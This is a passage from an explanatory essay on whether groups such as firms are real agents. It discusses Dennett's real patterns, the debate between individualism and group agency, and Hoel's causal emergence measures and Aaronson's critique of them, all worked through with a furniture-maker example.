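At 50% the blocks have disappeared, and mentioning them doesn't shorten the message. In the other pictures the pattern is real, though increasingly faint. The sender can also leave out the corrections and accept some wrong dots. How much error to accept depends on what the picture is for, and Dennett thought two people could reasonably choose differently, or even pick out different patterns in the same data.

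"The furniture maker raises its prices when timber gets more expensive" is this kind of description. It will be wrong in the occasional month when an order gets lost. A competitor can tolerate that error, but an auditor tracing the lost order will have to ask about individual employees.

Unlike the causal test for collective agency, this standard excludes the two independent shoppers, because describing them as a pair is no simpler than describing each separately. But a group of people squeezing through a doorway forms a real pattern without being an agent.

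Compression of past data is also too weak a test of whether a pattern is real. With enough ingenuity, someone can divide almost any set of records into pattern and noise in several ways, and some of these patterns will be accidents. The philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross therefore require a real pattern to be projectible as well, meaning it must support predictions about cases nobody has recorded yet. If Carol retires and Dan replaces her, someone who knows the firm's pricing policy can predict what Dan will do, but someone who has only a list of the three managers' habits can't. *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns* (Dewhurst, 2020) uses this requirement in its account of emergence.

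### Is talk about groups a shorthand?

The economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling argued in 1976 that a firm is a legal fiction that connects a set of contracts between people. In their view, asking what a firm wants is like asking what the wheat market wants, because the behaviour of both results from many individuals pursuing their own aims. Quinton's view that a group's belief is a summary of its members' beliefs belongs to the same tradition, usually called individualism.

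List and Pettit defended the opposite view in their book *Group Agency* (2011). They argued that talk of group agents is more than a metaphor and is hard to translate into talk about individuals. They claimed only that a group's attitudes can depend on its members' attitudes in complicated ways, not that groups have a mysterious extra ingredient. An example is the company that endorsed a sacrifice all its owners opposed.

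The individualist can reply that the complications are also facts about individuals. The firm's pricing policy exists because Ann will sign if she is on duty, Bob will replace her if she is ill, and the staff will obey whoever signs. An individualist who includes all these dispositions has left nothing out. She can also say what would have happened if Ann had stayed at home, so the realist can't accuse her of ignoring alternatives.

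That seems right, but her description treats the three signatures as interchangeable because they all trigger the same response. It therefore has the same structure as a description of the firm, even if it never uses the word "firm". The realist is then right about which structure explains the prices, though the firm needs no ingredient besides people and their habits, as the individualist argued. Their remaining dispute is mostly about whether to call the structure an entity.

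Realism is more convincing for some groups than for others. A bank can replace every employee over forty years and keep its lending rules, so an explanation that mentions the bank will outlast one that mentions its staff. But the two friends who cook dinner together will probably stop if one of them moves away.

### Scoring two descriptions of the same system

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel has tried to measure how much a higher level contributes. His measure works on systems that move between a fixed number of states, so we need a simpler version of the furniture maker, in which prices are either high or low. High prices need a new signature each week from one of the three managers, picked at random by the rota. Low prices need no signature. Prices stay at whichever level they start.

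| This week | Next week: high, Ann signs | High, Bob signs | High, Carol signs | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, whoever signed | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ | 0 |
| Low | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, imagines an experimenter who puts the system into each of its states equally often and records what happens next. The effective information is the average amount that the experimenter's choice reveals about the next state:

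$$EI=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\text{next}\mid do(s_i))\,\|\,E\big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of states, $do(s_i)$ means putting the system into state $i$, and $E$ is the average of all the resulting distributions. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the same Kullback–Leibler divergence as in the theory of pooled agents, now measured in bits.

In this example, $E$ gives each of the four states a probability of ¼. Putting the firm into any of its three high-price states rules out only the low-price state as the next state, which gives $\log_2(4/3)$ = 0.415 bits of information. Putting it into the low-price state determines the next state, which gives 2 bits. The average is (3 × 0.415 + 2)/4 = 0.81 bits.

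If we ignore who signs, two states remain, and each always leads to itself, so the effective information is exactly 1 bit. Hoel calls an increase of this kind causal emergence. The increase would be much larger if 999 managers could sign instead of three, because the detailed description would then have effective information of about 0.01 bits, while the two-state description would still have 1 bit.

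The score is size multiplied by effectiveness. Size is the logarithm of the number of states, and it falls from 2 to 1 when we ignore the signatures. Effectiveness measures how close each state comes to producing, with certainty, an effect that no other state shares, and it rises from 0.41 to 1. The score rises because the gain in effectiveness outweighs the loss in size.

Hoel compares a higher-level description to a code that protects a message against errors. Suppose a spy in the furniture maker's office can set its state, and her partner outside sees the state a week later. If she uses all four states as letters, the random rota will scramble most of her messages. Using only high and low gives her fewer letters, but each one arrives correctly. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed that every noisy channel has a maximum rate of reliable communication, and this two-letter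 code reaches that maximum here.

Some researchers think this vindicates beliefs and desires. Quanta Magazine's *A Theory of Reality as More Than the Sum of Its Parts* (2017) quotes the information theorist Simon DeDeo as saying that such higher-level states describe the real causes and that a more detailed description would miss them.

### Where the extra information comes from

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, objected that the gain results from a change in how the experimenter picks the states. When she tries all four states equally often, prices are high in three trials out of four. When she tries "high" and "low" equally often, they are high in only half. If we use the same mixture of trials for both descriptions, the difference disappears:

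| How the experimenter picks states | Detailed description | Two-state description |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four states equally often | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| High and low equally often | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Hoel's 0.81 comes from the top row and his 1 from the bottom row. Aaronson's point holds in general because anyone who knows the exact state can work out the higher-level state from it, so knowing the exact state can't make her predictions worse. Aaronson also doubted that reductionists had anything to fear, since they already accept that he scratched his nose because it itched and don't think this conflicts with physics.

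Hoel replied in *A primer on causal emergence* that each level needs its own experiment. If we had to weight higher-level states by the number of lower-level states inside them, we couldn't measure how strongly a light switch controls a bulb without counting the switch's atoms. In the furniture maker's case, the same weighting would make the link between this week's price and next week's appear weaker if another 996 people got the right to sign, even though prices would behave as before.

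That is a good reason to try "high" and "low" equally often when studying prices. It doesn't show that the detailed description misses anything, because someone using that description can run the same experiment and get the same 1 bit. Hoel's measure can identify a convenient level for intervening, but it can't establish DeDeo's stronger claim.

A high score can also hide differences among the states we merge. Suppose Ann always raises prices by 2% and Bob by 20%. The effect of "the firm raises its prices" on sales would then depend on who is likely to sign, and the average would describe neither case. Total cholesterol has posed the same problem in medicine, because it combines two types that affect the heart differently. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) therefore requires a usable coarse-graining to reproduce the system's higher-level behaviour with little error, and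 the higher-level state to be an adequate stand-in for the detailed states it summarises.

### Hoel's revision

*Quantifying emergent complexity* acknowledges that a theory of emergence shouldn't depend on one choice of experiment. The revised theory is based on two quantities that Hoel finds in many existing measures of causation. The sufficiency of a cause $c$ for an effect $e$ is the probability of the effect given the cause, and its necessity is one minus the probability of the effect without that cause:

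$$\mathrm{suff}=P(e\mid c)\qquad\qquad \mathrm{nec}=1-P(e\mid C,\neg c)$$

where $C$ is the set of possible causes. We average both over all the transitions, add them together and subtract 1, so that the maximum score is 1. With four equally likely states, the furniture maker's detailed description has an average sufficiency of 0.5 and an average necessity of 0.83, so it scores 0.33. The two-state description scores 1, because high prices are both sufficient and necessary for high prices a week later. This stays true if we keep the original mixture, in which prices are high three-quarters of the time.

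So the gain no longer depends on switching experiments. Hoel also offers an information-based version of the score, in which the gain is smaller. With the same mixture at both levels, the score rises from 0.41 to 0.81. This gain comes entirely from having fewer states, because both descriptions still carry 0.81 bits and the score divides that by the maximum possible for the number of states, which is 2 bits for four states and 1 bit for two.

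The version with sufficiency and necessity is more interesting, but it also scores the two descriptions on different predictions. It scores the detailed description on predicting who will sign next week, which nobody can do, and the two-state description on predicting only the price. If we score both descriptions on predicting the price, the detailed state is perfectly sufficient, because knowing that Ann signed this week tells us prices will be high next week. Its average necessity is only 0.5, since Bob's or Carol's signature would have had the same effect. The two-state description still scores 1 on both sufficiency and necessity.

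The remaining gap is in necessity, because the detailed description includes more in the cause than the effect needed. *Quantifying emergent complexity* makes the same point with a thermostat that reads 20°C. One could predict the reading from the exact positions of the air molecules, but many other arrangements would have produced the same reading, whereas the temperature had to be 20°C. Hoel's revision therefore answers Aaronson's criticism only in part. It gives a reason to prefer the higher-level cause that doesn't depend on changing the experiment, but it is Yablo's reason and not extra information at the higher level.

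*Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) found gains at higher levels with many measures of causation and several ways of choosing the experiment. Average effective information showed no gain with the observed frequencies of the states, as Aaronson had pointed out. The agreement among the other measures is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all combine sufficiency and necessity in some way.

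The revised theory also gives credit to several levels at once, whereas the original selected only one. Merging only Ann's and Bob's states raises the furniture maker's score from 0.33 to 0.52, and merging Carol's state with theirs raises it to 1. The intermediate step gets a credit of 0.19, although Ann and Bob are not a meaningful unit within the firm and we could just as well have started with Bob and Carol. Hoel acknowledges that his results depend on the chosen sequence of mergers. *Engineering Emergence* (Jansma and Hoel, 2025) extends the analysis to a system's full range of scales and classifies systems by whether most of the causal contribution comes from the top or the bottom.

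The gains come from reducing uncertainty, so they vanish if each detailed state leads with certainty to its own distinct result. Hoel leaves open whether fundamental physics is like this, so causal emergence may reflect the models we use and not the world itself. The question makes little difference to firms, since no theory of employees is nearly that precise.

Dewhurst concludes that Hoel's emergence is weak, in that it concerns which description explains and predicts better and adds no new causal power. Nobody can change the furniture maker's decision without changing something about the people who work there, so every intervention on the firm is also an intervention on its parts. Hoel's position is compatible with much of this, because he accepts that the lower level determines everything about the higher one.

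### From explanation to goals

A higher layer explains something of its own if its states predict one another well enough without details from below, its effects depend on those states and not on how the parts realise them, and the description still works when some of the parts change. The furniture maker meets these conditions as long as any manager on duty would sign and the staff would obey. The employees needn't share a belief about why prices are rising. The company-level description doesn't explain anything that facts about individuals couldn't, because a sufficiently detailed account of the employees would contain the same structure.

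None of this gives the firm a goal. Temperature explains a thermostat's reading, but the air in the room has no goal of being warm. In the simplified version of the furniture maker, high prices lead to high prices, but this persistence is no more a goal than a boulder's tendency to stay where it is.

A goal has to explain why a system's behaviour changes. Suppose the government limits the price of chairs, and a furniture maker switches to cheaper timber. When a shortage makes that timber unavailable, the firm closes its least profitable shop. These actions have little in common except that both protect the firm's profit margin. Someone who ascribes that goal to the firm can predict that it will look for another way to save money if the lease prevents it from closing the shop. Someone with only a description of the pricing policy can't predict this.

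The goal then relates to the firm's actions as the firm's decision related to the three signatures, since many different means would serve it. We can also ask again which level makes the difference. If the managers receive a bonus tied to the profit margin, their own wish for money may explain everything, and the firm's goal may be just the goal they share. A researcher could check what happens when managers without a bonus take over. If they still protect the margin because the budget rules and reporting procedures lead them to, there is a good case that the goal belongs to the firm. If the firm stops protecting its margin when Ann leaves, the goal was probably hers.
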